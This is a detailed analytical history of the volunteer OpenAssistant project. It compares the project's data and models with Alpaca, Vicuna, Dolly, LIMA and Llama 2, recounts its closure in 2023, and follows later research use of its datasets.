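The workers and GPT-4 ranked the models in the same order. OpenAssistant's lead over Dolly is especially informative because both models were built on Pythia, whereas Vicuna and Koala were built on LLaMA, a stronger base. Based on their ratings, the workers would have preferred OpenAssistant to Dolly about 74% of the time. Dolly's training data came from employees of the software company Databricks, while OpenAssistant's model had also learned from synthetic data, so the lead can't be credited to the volunteers' work alone.

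The study didn't include gpt-3.5-turbo, so it can't settle how close OpenAssistant came to ChatGPT. It did use the same fourth Pythia version as the Arena, as Hugging Face confirmed in reply to a question from tju01, in *Which OpenAssistant model was used for "Human & GPT-4 Evaluations"?*

Another ranking by crowd workers, *LLMFAO*, put this Pythia version 51st in a list of at least 59 entries, two places below Dolly-12B and five above Koala. That reverses the order from Hugging Face's raters and the Arena, where Koala was well ahead of OpenAssistant and Dolly well behind. The three models' *LLMFAO* scores were close, so their exact places probably mean little.

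## Faster and better-funded rivals in 2023

Stanford, LMSYS and Databricks each announced an assistant in the five weeks before OpenAssistant's April release, and Meta followed in July. The Stanford and LMSYS teams trained on answers from OpenAI's models and each spent a few hundred dollars. Meta bought 27,540 human-written answers, fewer than half as many as OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote, but it also collected 1.4 million comparisons between answers, more than twice the total number of tasks the volunteers completed.

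| Assistant | Announced in 2023 | Examples | Who wrote the answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13 March | 52,000 instructions with answers | An OpenAI model | Under $500 for data, under $100 for training |
| Vicuna-13B | 30 March | About 70,000 conversations | ChatGPT | About $300 for training |
| Dolly 2.0 | 12 April | 15,015 instructions with answers | Databricks employees | Staff time |
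| OpenAssistant | 15 April | About 61,000 answers and 33,000 comparisons | Volunteers | Unpaid work and donated computers |
| Llama 2-Chat | July | 27,540 answers and 1,418,091 comparisons | Paid annotators | Annotation, plus 3.3 million processor-hours for the base models |

OpenAssistant uploaded its first Pythia model four days before Stanford announced Alpaca. But its volunteers needed months to write their answers, while Stanford's researchers could request answers from OpenAI's servers.

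### What each group gave up

For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project. They showed some of these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as examples and had it write more, until they had 52,000. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on them took three hours on eight A100 processors. The five student authors then compared Alpaca's replies with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

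Taori and colleagues published Alpaca's data but allowed only academic use. LLaMA's licence required this, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models, and the researchers considered Alpaca's safety measures inadequate. They later took down the public demo because of hosting costs and weak content filters.

LMSYS trained Vicuna on conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT, so the questions came from people and the answers from ChatGPT. In *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS accepted the same commercial restrictions as Stanford and said it had no plan to release the conversations, so outsiders couldn't inspect them.

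In the title of its announcement, LMSYS advertised Vicuna as having 90% of ChatGPT's quality, though it called the test behind this figure "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 had scored both models' answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693, which put Vicuna at 92% of ChatGPT's score.

Databricks also began with training data generated by another company's model. The data came from ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), so OpenAI's terms barred commercial use. On 24 March, *Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reported that Databricks had taught an older six-billion-parameter model to follow instructions in 30 minutes on one machine. In VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, the first open, instruction-following LLM for commercial use*, Databricks' chief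 executive, Ali Ghodsi, described models with such restrictions as being under "industrial capture".

The company then had its employees write replacements in what Ghodsi called a "gamified" process, which resembles OpenAssistant's points and leaderboards. About 5,000 employees took part, according to Willison, so each wrote three examples on average. Databricks released the examples for any use, including commercial use.

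In return, Databricks accepted a much smaller, English-only dataset with no rankings for training a reward model. Everyone who wrote it worked for the same software company, and Ghodsi acknowledged to Tech Brew that this made them a biased sample. Databricks says Dolly 2.0 is "not a state-of-the-art model".

Dolly 2.0 was the closest rival to OpenAssistant's April model. It came out three days earlier, used the same Pythia-12B base, and was trained only on human-written examples, according to the announcement reposted by the blog Stephen's Lighthouse as *Free Dolly*. The OpenAssistant model was trained on both human-written and synthetic data. Kilcher and colleagues' claim in April to have the first large, fully open assistant trained on human data is therefore hard to accept, unless one counts from the Pythia version of 9 March.

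### OpenAssistant's case against synthetic data

Kilcher and colleagues argue that synthetic datasets are limited because they rely on a fixed list of instruction types. They add that although people wrote Vicuna's questions, a language model still generated the answers. In their view, even a large, well-trained base model wouldn't become a capable assistant without broad, high-quality data.

Stanford's team started with 175 examples and used text-davinci-003 to generate new instructions from them, so the point about a fixed list is too strong. The new instructions may well have been more like the originals than real users' requests are, but that objection doesn't apply to Vicuna, whose questions came from real users.

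In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, measured how varied ChatGPT users' questions were. They collected ChatGPT conversations, mostly from ShareGPT, and compared each question with the one most similar to it. The overlap in wording averaged 8%, compared with 61% in a collection of academic tasks rewritten as instructions. Variety was therefore not a good reason to prefer volunteers' prompts to those of ChatGPT's users.

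OpenAssistant's team evidently thought synthetic answers were good enough to be of some use, since it trained most of its models partly on them.

### Models that copied ChatGPT's style

Gudibande and colleagues tested how much a weaker model gains from training on ChatGPT's answers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, with up to 13 billion parameters, on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. They had 71 paid workers compare the models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts. Three workers judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which reply, and the majority decided.

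The workers rated about 70% of the best model's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But training on more of ChatGPT's answers soon stopped improving the ratings, and it didn't improve the models' scores on exam questions, programming or factual knowledge.

The clearest result came from Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The researchers trained separate models on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test.

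| Base model | Score before fine-tuning | After general ChatGPT conversations | After ChatGPT answers in the style of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on general conversations made both models worse at the test, but the narrow training closed more than half of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT.

The workers seem to have given high ratings because of style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, and the model with the most training did so 81% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of plain LLaMA's replies to have an authoritative tone, compared with 98% of the most-trained model's. In one example about machine learning, the imitation model's answer matched ChatGPT's layout and confident tone but was completely wrong.

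Gudibande and colleagues didn't train a model on human answers for comparison, so their results don't show that human-written data works better. They argue that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning only teaches it how to present what it knows. That would also apply to fine-tuning on human answers. The volunteers' training threads came to about 14 million tokens, less than a tenth of the largest set of ChatGPT answers in the study. OpenAssistant's LLaMA-30B scored slightly lower on exam questions than its base model, which fits this explanation.

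Gudibande and colleagues also warn against fine-tuning on facts the base model hasn't learned, because this may teach it to guess. If a volunteer looked up an obscure date and wrote it into an answer, training on that answer could cause the same problem as training on one from ChatGPT.

The study supports OpenAssistant's case for independence from OpenAI. The imitation models became less toxic because they learned to refuse as ChatGPT does. Many developers would welcome this, but OpenAssistant wanted an assistant that warned people and then answered. Imitation also makes some research questions hard to answer, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how it produced the model that generated the training data. The volunteers' corpus was valuable to alignment researchers largely because its origins and rules were public.

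Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a group with a strong enough base model can copy another assistant's manner without paying for human data, which suggests that imitation was the better choice for anyone who only wanted a useful assistant. They recommend working on better base models, which a volunteer project had no means of training.

### LIMA and its 1,000 examples

The same month, a team mostly from Meta questioned whether fine-tuning required a large dataset. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples without RLHF. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and picked 50 from a collection of academic tasks.

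Crowd workers compared LIMA's replies with other models' on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's reply or saw no significant difference in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Claude and 43% with GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's reply in the other 57% of its comparisons with LIMA. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size that Zhou and colleagues had trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples.

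They then varied the training data for a smaller LLaMA model and had ChatGPT grade its replies from one to six. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Training on up to 16 times as much filtered data made almost no difference.

However, adding a few conversations to LIMA's training data made it much better at dialogue. The original model, trained only on single questions and answers, failed in 15 of 42 turns when people chatted with it. A version retrained with 30 added sample dialogues failed in one of 46. The test covered only ten conversations, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

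In 2026, the teaching text *Deep Learning for Physicists* still recommended a few carefully chosen examples over a large, unbalanced set.

Zhou and colleagues cite OpenAssistant among "multi-million-example datasets", which greatly exaggerates its size, but OASST1's roughly 10,000 finished trees were still far more than LIMA needed. LIMA also shows that the web held more usable answers than OpenAssistant's plan assumed, at least for someone who needed only 750 and filtered strictly.

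The team wanted prompts to be varied but answers to share one consistent style. A crowd of 13,500 people is good at producing varied prompts, but their answers will vary just as much. On this view, the volunteers' rankings may have been more useful than the number of their answers, because the rankings let a developer keep only the best answers. OpenAssistant did this for its first Falcon model.

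The rest of the corpus is still useful despite LIMA's results, because a thousand examples can't train a reward model or cover 35 languages. LIMA gave safe replies to only 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it was less robust than commercial products. Their main evidence is crowd workers' preferences, which the Berkeley study had found to be easily swayed by style.

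### What Meta paid for

Meta's researchers reached a similar conclusion about written answers, then spent heavily on comparisons. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) found that many public instruction datasets lacked variety and quality. They set aside millions of those examples, got better results from several thousand commissioned from vendors, and stopped collecting once they had 27,540.

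*Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* reports that, in a manual check of 180 examples, the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. It explains that people write unevenly, so a model that imitates them learns from their worst answers as well as their best. But people can often recognise a better answer than they could write.

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose the better of two replies from different versions of the model and rated how much better it was. Meta collected these judgements in weekly batches and kept updating the model that wrote the replies, because a reward model can quickly become less accurate as the assistant changes.

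Meta's experience partly supports the OpenAssistant team's suspicion that ranking mostly human-written replies had weakened its RLHF. But Touvron and colleagues mixed public comparisons of text from other sources into Meta's data and saw no harm, so the volunteers' rankings were probably less useful for RLHF than fresh comparisons, but not damaging. OpenAssistant also had very few rankings. Meta had about 43 times as many comparisons, and its reward models were still improving as it added more.

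Touvron and colleagues at Meta compared one of OpenAssistant's reward models with their own. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, OpenAssistant's model picked the reply that people preferred 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance. GPT-4 scored 58.6% and Meta's helpfulness model 63.2%. Meta's model had an advantage because it was trained on similar data, and OpenAssistant's was built on a small, older language model. OpenAssistant's reward model had also probably learned mainly from earlier public comparisons, so its score is weak evidence about the quality of the volunteers' rankings.

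Volunteers couldn't easily match Meta's work on Llama 2 because of its scale. The 1.4 million comparisons would have cost about $700,000 if each took two minutes at $15 an hour, roughly what the Berkeley team paid its raters. The true cost was probably higher, since Meta's annotators also wrote the prompts. Pretraining the models would have cost another $5 million at about $1.56 per processor-hour, the discounted rate implied by Vicuna's training bill.

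The largest Llama 2-Chat model, with 70 billion parameters, roughly matched gpt-3.5-turbo in Meta's own test. Raters preferred its reply in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, so it won about 53% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Three raters judged each of about 4,000 prompts, while OpenAssistant's survey used only 22 prompts. But Meta's test included no coding or reasoning prompts, and the Llama 2 base model was well behind GPT-3.5 at programming.

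### How Llama 2-Chat changed OpenAssistant's position

Until July, Meta had released base models and left others to turn them into assistants. Touvron and colleagues wrote that no public model was a suitable substitute for ChatGPT, because companies fine-tuned their products heavily, at great expense and often in secret. Meta now filled the gap that OpenAssistant had set out to fill, with a free assistant that most businesses could use commercially.

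The release of Llama 2 also helped OpenAssistant by giving it a stronger base model, which it could never have trained itself. Pretraining the largest version took 1.7 million GPU-hours, or about 25 years on a machine with eight A100s. But when OpenAssistant fine-tuned Llama 2 in August, it was competing with Meta, which had put its own chat version through five rounds of RLHF, while OpenAssistant used only SFT.

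Volunteers could still do some things that Meta hadn't. Touvron and colleagues describe Llama 2-Chat's abilities in languages other than English as fragile and admit that it sometimes refuses or adds warnings too readily. Meta also kept its demonstrations and comparisons private. Both Meta and OpenAI restricted the use of their models' output, so a developer who wanted to build a different assistant within their terms still needed conversations written by people. OASST1 offered these for free.

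## The closing of the project in October 2023

On 24 October 2023, Yannic Kilcher announced the end of OpenAssistant in a YouTube video called *OpenAssistant is Completed*. As Willison summarises it, the founders declared victory because other teams were already training on the volunteers' data, but admitted that they could no longer justify the effort of running the servers and moderation teams.

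The volunteers had nearly stopped contributing by October 2023. Before the April release, they finished about 3,700 conversation trees per month, but from late August they probably finished only about 100 per month.

### What closed and what stayed online

The organisers followed the video with a blog post on 25 October. They also put a notice at the top of the README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces: "OpenAssistant is completed, and the project is now finished."

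Data collection continued after the video. The newest message in OASST2, the final dataset, dates from the morning of 5 November, 12 days later.

The chat service also closed, though the exact day is unclear. The organisers of HACKnight 2023, a Swiss hackathon, told participants that the online chatbot was no longer available. They instead used HuggingChat, a rival service running Llama 2, to write some challenges based on OpenAssistant's README.

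The code, data and models stayed public, according to the European Open Source AI Index, which tracks the openness of AI models, although some pages with training logs no longer opened. The description of the last tagged version in LAION's code reads "deployment workflows for bye". LAION left the repository open to changes, and in a copy from March 2025 the README still included an invitation to log in and start chatting.

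OASST2 appeared two months later. Köpf created its Hugging Face page on 24 December 2023, according to the file history of OpenAssistant's *oasst2* (2023).

### The reasons the team gave

The founders said they closed the project mainly because of the effort it required. Donors had supplied much of the computing power, but someone still had to keep the website running and supervise the moderators.

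A member of the team gave a slightly different reason in a public discussion on the project's GitHub page. This person wrote that the "core problem" was that all the founding members had other obligations, such as jobs, companies and other projects, and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to contribute or take over the management. They added that anyone who wanted to revive OpenAssistant could get in touch.

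The two explanations are compatible, since the workload was too much for the people who were left and nobody was replacing them. More than 13,500 people wrote or judged messages for OpenAssistant, and 326 contributed code. But someone who wrote a single message couldn't necessarily administer a database, and in April The Decoder reported a core team of just over 20 developers and experts, plus moderators.

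In an interview that Krohn published on 21 November, Kilcher called the data "the main success of the project" and thought the models mattered less because other people could also train models. Kilcher added that the project was still collecting data but that "interest has waned". The interview probably took place before the closure, so it is evidence of how Kilcher saw the project before having to explain why it was ending.

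### What the servers and moderators had to handle

The chat service needed graphics processors at all hours. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so each copy needs a large data-centre processor or several smaller ones, and can serve only a limited number of people at once. For example, eight processors running day and night would cost about $9,100 a month at $1.56 per processor-hour, the rate implied by Vicuna's training bill. Fine-tuning the April Pythia model on the volunteers' data would have taken about an hour on the same eight processors and cost roughly $12.

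Demand sometimes exceeded what the service could handle. In April, LAION joked that YouTube was on fire with OpenAssistant videos, "almost as much as our servers". According to a user's bug report of 29 June, copied in Good First Issue's *Website handle server errors more gracefully* (2023), one of the two 30-billion-parameter models had been down since about 25 June, when the service passed roughly 3,000 simultaneous requests. The user also reported that two days later the site began showing new replies only when people reloaded the page, and that by 28 June it often showed only an error message.

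Moderation was a separate job, and people had to review every message. Volunteers or moderators had rejected or deleted 19,296 of the 208,584 messages in OASST2, or about one in eleven.

The developers kept building moderation tools after the April launch. LAION's *Releases*, the change notes for each version of the software, list Discord alerts to moderators about flagged messages, a way for moderators to edit messages, and a history of those edits. The chat also had a safety component that reported to the main server whenever it intervened.

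Holding users' accounts and private chats brought legal duties. LAION is based in Germany, where data-protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and the developers added a page for deleting an account. They also let users keep individual chats out of the training data. Copyright could also create work. Contributors had doubled a set of wikiHow questions and answers to about 16,000, but removed it three versions later at wikiHow's request.

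Moderators have less to check when fewer people write messages, but the servers, accounts and legal duties stay about the same. The founders' complaint about overhead was therefore more convincing in October, when the site was producing very little, than it would have been in March.

### How far data collection had slowed

The volunteers' work slowed after April 2023. OpenAssistant published 10,364 finished trees that month, and the final count in its *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* is 13,854. The oldest message in OASST2 dates from 16 January 2023, so the volunteers finished three quarters of the trees in the first 86 days and the rest over the next 207.

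On 25 August, OpenAssistant (2023) published an export of 13,627 of the best conversation threads, which helps to date the slowdown more precisely. The table assumes that each thread came from a different finished tree, which seems likely but isn't certain.

| Period in 2023 | Finished trees added | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January to 12 April | 10,364 | about 3,670 |
| 12 April to 25 August | 3,263 | about 740 |
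| 25 August to 5 November | 227 | about 100 |

Over the whole period after April, contributors completed about 510 trees a month, a seventh of the earlier rate. This comparison doesn't depend on the August export. It may overstate the later pace, because some of the trees finished after April must have been partly written before then. OASST1 also had 10,968 complete trees before the organisers filtered it, and starting from that number would lower the later pace to about 420 a month.

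The slowdown is smaller when measured in messages. The finished trees had 88,838 messages in April and 135,174 in the final dataset, but the second number includes 4,376 deleted messages. Without those, the volunteers added about 42,000 messages after April, or around 6,200 a month, a fifth of the earlier pace of about 31,400. The new trees averaged 12 messages each, well above the original goal of nine, so the organisers had probably changed the settings to allow larger trees.

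Contributors started few new conversations after April, partly because the site limited the number of waiting prompts. The total number of trees rose by only 4,145, from 66,497 to 70,642. When collection ended, 44,550 prompts were still in the lottery and another 3,102 trees were partly grown.

Some language communities stayed more active than others. The number of Russian messages rose by 76% after April, compared with 18% for English and 10% for Spanish. The number of Slovak messages rose from 19 to 410, but none are in finished trees. Volunteers also added Bavarian and Swabian, writing 217 messages in Bavarian and 23 in Swabian.

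### Whether rivals caused the slowdown

Neither Willison's summary of the video nor the team member's comment mentions rivals, though competition from companies is a plausible reason for the decline, especially after Meta gave away Llama 2-Chat in July. In the interview with Krohn, Kilcher said that open-source work had become harder since "giant companies and entire nation-states" had joined in, and gave Arab universities as the example of state backing. But Kilcher was answering a question about how to encourage open AI in general, and didn't give this as a reason for closing OpenAssistant.

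The dates also don't fit Llama 2-Chat well, at least for the software. GitHub numbers bug reports and proposed code changes in a single sequence, so the numbers are a rough measure of activity. The dated entries in LAION's *Issues* and LAION's *Pull requests*, together with the bug report of 29 June, give these rates:

| Period | New entries | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2022 to 29 June 2023 | 3,533 | 18 |
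| 29 June to 16 July | 42 | 2.5 |
| 16 July to 2 August | 53 | 3.1 |
| 2 August to 17 September | 63 | 1.4 |
| 17 September to 28 October | 29 | 0.7 |

Llama 2-Chat can't have started the slowdown in development, because activity had already fallen to a small fraction of its earlier average when Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July. Activity didn't drop further in the next two weeks. Llama 2-Chat may have made returning to the project less attractive, which would fit the further decline in August.

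The measure is crude because it includes automatic updates and counts a one-line fix the same as a major feature. It also excludes the work of the people writing conversations, whose pace between April and August is known only as an average. Earlier rivals such as Vicuna and Falcon could have drawn some of them away. It's at least as likely that many volunteers saw the April release as the natural end of their work, or had grown tired of the repetitive tasks.

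### What the organisers had planned and what they delivered

| Original plan | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 50,000 human-written answers | About 61,000 by April |
| Rankings of the project's own models' replies | Started in March, on a small scale |
| RLHF, repeated with fresh rankings | An RLHF version of LLaMA-30B in May, but none of the later base models |
| Search and outside tools | A basic plugin system and a web retriever |
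| Personalisation | Saved settings and custom instructions |
| An assistant for ordinary hardware | Possible with compressed models |

Ranking the models' own replies was the most important part of the plan that the organisers left unfinished. According to the May 2023 version of Wikipedia's article on OpenAssistant, the site started offering replies from early Pythia models for ranking on 10 March. But few of OASST1's messages are synthetic, and in October the team was still only planning a larger round of rankings.

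The chat service could have supplied some of the missing feedback. The developers asked users in the README to give each reply a thumbs up or down, and added reminders and a script for exporting the chats. These ratings were of the project's own models, while most of the volunteers' rankings were not. However, each thumb rated a single reply rather than comparing two, and users' private chats would have been much harder to release than messages written for publication. The OASST2 files contain conversation trees, prompts and rejected messages from the collection site, but no separate set of chat ratings.

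The roadmap had promised third-party extensions for the second quarter of 2023, and the developers had a basic plugin system by early May. A plugin is an outside web service with a machine-readable description that the assistant uses to determine what to request. The developers later let users see the assistant's intermediate steps and limited their number. They added a plugin for retrieving web pages by the end of June, about three months after the roadmap's date for search.

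These features were still fairly experimental. When the model generated a tool request, the software originally chose the first available tool that was at least 75% similar to the request. A contributor then changed it to choose the closest match. OpenAssistant's wider work on looking up information had not gone beyond documentation and summaries of research papers. The spring change notes list no work on device control, which the roadmap had also scheduled for the second quarter.

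How well the organisers met their hardware goal depends on which hardware counts as ordinary. At two bytes each, the parameters of Pythia-12B alone fill a 24-gigabyte graphics card. One commenter on GitHub, who had 11 gigabytes, thought the average user had far less and called an assistant for everyone "utopian". But compressing the parameters to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, reduces Pythia-12B to about 6 gigabytes and a 30-billion-parameter model to about 15. In its documentation, LAION promised only models that could run on consumer hardware "with some effort". The project met that standard, although the best models it could offer for such hardware were still much weaker than ChatGPT.

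### Completed or abandoned

Some users thought "completed" was the wrong word. JuliaBonita made the angriest complaint in *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, a GitHub post written before Kilcher's video, accusing the founders of promising a revolution on the homepage and in Kilcher's videos, then going silent as the project collapsed. The post describes downloading the models as the remaining option, which suggests the chat had already stopped working.

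A contributor replied that such projects are expensive and that everyone involved was basically a volunteer with a job and a life. The contributor agreed that communication had been poor, but pointed out that Kilcher had posted an announcement on Discord on 28 September. JuliaBonita guessed in reply that fewer than 1% of the people who cared about OpenAssistant used Discord. The criticism is fair, because most people who only wrote messages or used the chat had no reason to follow a Discord channel.

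JuliaBonita also argued that funding was never the real problem, since leaders who communicate well attract money. This argument is much less convincing. A clearer explanation in September would have prevented some confusion, but it wouldn't have paid for the servers or given the founders more free time.

The founders have a good case that the dataset was always the main aim and, if so, they completed the project. In their first roadmap, they described data collection as the bulk of the work, and they passed their target for human-written answers by April. They also published everything somebody else would need to continue.

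But the founders had also written that they would not stop at replicating ChatGPT, and they never managed to replicate it. They spent the six months after the dataset's release on a chat service, plugins and new models, so the data was probably not all they wanted. "Completed" is accurate for the dataset but overstates what happened with the assistant, which the founders gave up because they no longer had enough people to run it.

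## What others did with the data

OpenAssistant's founders justified closing the project partly by pointing out that other teams were already training on the volunteers' data. Researchers were still using the data in 2026, though several later projects have made more use of the volunteers' questions than of their answers.

### Guanaco and training on a single graphics card

The best early example came a month after the April release. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's LLaMA base models on OASST1 to produce a family of assistants called Guanaco. They used only the highest-ranked reply at each level of a conversation tree, which left 9,209 conversations, and went through these a little over three times in training.

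Ordinary fine-tuning of LLaMA-65B takes more than 780 gigabytes of memory. Dettmers and colleagues reduced this to less than 48 gigabytes, which let them fine-tune the model on one professional graphics card in 24 hours. Fine-tuning the 33-billion-parameter model, which OpenAssistant called LLaMA-30B, took less than 12 hours on a consumer card with 24 gigabytes. At Vicuna's rate of $1.56 per processor-hour, the 24-hour run would have cost about $37.

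Part of the saving comes from compressing the base model. QLoRA stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, so each parameter can take only 16 different values. Since most parameters in a trained network are close to zero, the method spaces the allowed values more closely there. Each block of 64 parameters also needs a scaling constant, and compressing those constants saves about 3 gigabytes on the largest model.

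The rest comes from leaving the compressed parameters alone during training. Where a layer would normally multiply its input X by a matrix W, the new output is

Y = XW + s·X·L₁·L₂

Only the two thin matrices L₁ and L₂ change, and s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. The team used an inner dimension of 64, so L₁ and L₂ together contain about one million, or 1.6% as many.

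In April, OpenAssistant's volunteers couldn't have fine-tuned its larger models at home. By late May, a method from Dettmers and colleagues let anyone with a top-end gaming card do so using the volunteers' data. They hadn't shown that the method matched full fine-tuning on the two largest models, because the comparison would have cost too much.

### OASST1 against other datasets

The April preference study couldn't separate the effect of the volunteers' conversations from that of the synthetic data mixed in with them. Dettmers and colleagues came much closer by fine-tuning the same base models on one dataset at a time. GPT-4 then marked each model's answers to the 80 questions from Vicuna's launch, and the team expressed the total as a percentage of ChatGPT's. These are the results for LLaMA-13B, with scores on the MMLU exam questions alongside:

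| Training data | Examples | Share of ChatGPT's score | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | 9,209 | 90.4% | 46.4 |
| Alpaca | 51,942 | 69.4% | 47.8 |
| Anthropic's preference data | 160,800 | 62.5% | 44.6 |
| Chip2, another LAION dataset | 210,289 | 59.5% | 41.6 |
| FLAN v2, academic tasks | about 450,000 | 47.0% | 51.4 |
| None (base model) | – | – | 46.9 |

OASST1 was the smallest dataset and produced by far the best chatbot, but it didn't improve the exam score. FLAN v2 raised the exam score but produced the worst chatbot. Dettmers and colleagues conclude that how well a dataset suits the task matters more than its size.

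This is the strongest evidence that the volunteers' work was good, but the gap to Alpaca is probably exaggerated. In training, the team cut off Alpaca's answers at 128 tokens but OASST1's conversations at 512, so the OASST1 models had more chance to learn to write long answers, which GPT-4 tends to rate higher. The result also depends on the volunteers' rankings, since the team trained only on the replies the volunteers had ranked first.

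### Guanaco's scores against ChatGPT

The largest Guanaco model scored 99.3% of ChatGPT's total, averaged over two runs, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. GPT-4, the judge, scored Guanaco at 101.9% when Guanaco's answer came first and 96.7% when ChatGPT's did. Swapping the order therefore changed the score by more than the reported difference between the models.

OpenAssistant's own RLHF version of LLaMA-30B scored 94.9% in the same results. Its scores and margin of error are identical to Vicuna's, so one of the two sets may be a copying error.

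Dettmers and colleagues put more trust in direct comparisons, which they turned into Elo ratings. They used the 80 Vicuna questions and 953 user messages from the part of OASST1 they had kept out of training. The last column converts the ratings into expected wins.

| Judge and questions | Guanaco-65B | ChatGPT | Guanaco's implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers, 80 questions | 1023 | 916 | 65% |
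| GPT-4, 80 questions | 1022 | 966 | 58% |
| GPT-4, 953 OASST1 messages | 1008 | 1015 | 49% |

Guanaco's lead disappeared on the largest set of questions, even though those questions came from the same community as its training data. Some of the workers' ratings are also hard to believe. Workers rated the smallest Guanaco, with seven billion parameters, at 1010, one point above the 33-billion version and 94 points above ChatGPT, while GPT-4 rated it well below ChatGPT.

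In the abstract that reports the 99.3% score, the researchers also write that current chatbot benchmarks can't be trusted to measure how good a chatbot is. The workers agreed only moderately with one another, and GPT-4 agreed even less with the workers' majority. GPT-4 also rated its own answers much more highly than people did. When the researchers themselves compared answers from Guanaco and ChatGPT, they often disagreed about which was better.

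Their examples include some plain failures. Asked to factorise 1833, Guanaco called it a prime number and then gave factors for it anyway. (The correction in the paper, 3 × 17 × 43, is wrong too. The answer is 3 × 13 × 47.)

Dettmers and colleagues describe Guanaco as the only top model in their comparison trained without proprietary data, because OpenAssistant's guidelines forbade the use of GPT models. Not every volunteer necessarily followed this rule. When asked the time, Guanaco apologised and said that "as an AI language model" it had no access to real-time information. Volunteers may have pasted in ChatGPT text that the organisers' searches missed, or they may have thought an assistant should talk this way.

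### OASST1 in later training mixtures

After 2023, OASST1 appears mostly as a small part of larger training datasets. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe from the American non-profit institute Ai2 for turning base models into assistants, combines public datasets with examples synthesised for particular skills. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) breaks down the recipe's 939,344 fine-tuning examples by source and lists OASST1 under general conversation. If Ai2 took one conversation per tree, as the Guanaco team did, OASST1 makes up about 1% of the mixture.

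Other developers then used the whole mixture. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) trained its model on it for two passes, so the model learned from the OpenAssistant volunteers' writing without the team having to select it. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) builds on earlier open datasets, including Tülu 3's, and some of the volunteers' writing may have carried over. But the new fine-tuning data for its reasoning models includes synthetic examples in which a model reasons at length before answering, which OASST1 lacks because volunteers wrote only the answer.

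Training data has moved further from ordinary conversation since then. Many of the fine-tuning sources in *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), a fully open recipe, record AI agents working at a computer terminal or searching the web. One source, apparently generated with the Kimi K2.5 model, supplied 901,452 examples, about 65 times the number of finished conversation trees that OpenAssistant's volunteers produced in ten months. Human-written chat, however good, would now cover only part of what developers want an assistant to do.

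### The questions outlast the answers

*On the Way to LLM Personalization* (Magister, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can remember past chats, using 100 opening prompts from OpenAssistant's data. The researchers needed only plausible user prompts, so they had Llama 3 write the replies instead of using the volunteers' replies. They then trained the model on questions about each exchange. It answered 81.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 83.5% for a system that looked the conversations up.

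The volunteers seem to have been good at writing such questions. In *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) catalogued 129 public collections and chose seven for close analysis. One was OASST1, from which they kept 22,079 English prompts. Of the seven, OASST1 and ShareGPT, the shared ChatGPT conversations used to train Vicuna, had the most similar vocabulary. Their prompts were also equally varied in meaning, with an average distance of 0.79 from the centre of each collection, compared with 0.75 for Dolly and 0.55 for a set of medical questions.

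Zhang and colleagues attribute the similarity to both collections containing conversations between people and language models. That isn't quite right for OASST1, where people also wrote most of the assistant's replies. This makes the finding more impressive, because volunteers inventing requests for an imagined assistant came close to what ChatGPT's users actually typed. The volunteers may have drawn on the role-play prompts circulating online in early 2023, which also contain "You to act as", a characteristic phrase in OASST1.

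*OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) trains models to behave like people, so that developers can test assistants on simulated users. Its 62 public sources include OASST1 and OASST2. For conversations with an assistant, the model learns to write the user's messages and treats the assistant's replies as context, the reverse of how OpenAssistant trained its own models.

In one test of simulated customers, the finished eight-billion-parameter model matched real people's reactions almost as well as other people did, scoring 93.2 against their 93.5. Its score on the test's overall measure was much lower, at 75.4 against 92.7. OpenAssistant's data is a tiny part of the 21.4 million interactions in the corpus, so it can explain little of either result.

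The OpenAssistant data is also an awkward fit for the purpose. Where a source doesn't describe the speakers, Zhou and colleagues have a language model invent a character for each side of the conversation. But several volunteers often wrote the user's messages in an OpenAssistant thread, so a model trained on that thread learns to imitate a single invented person.

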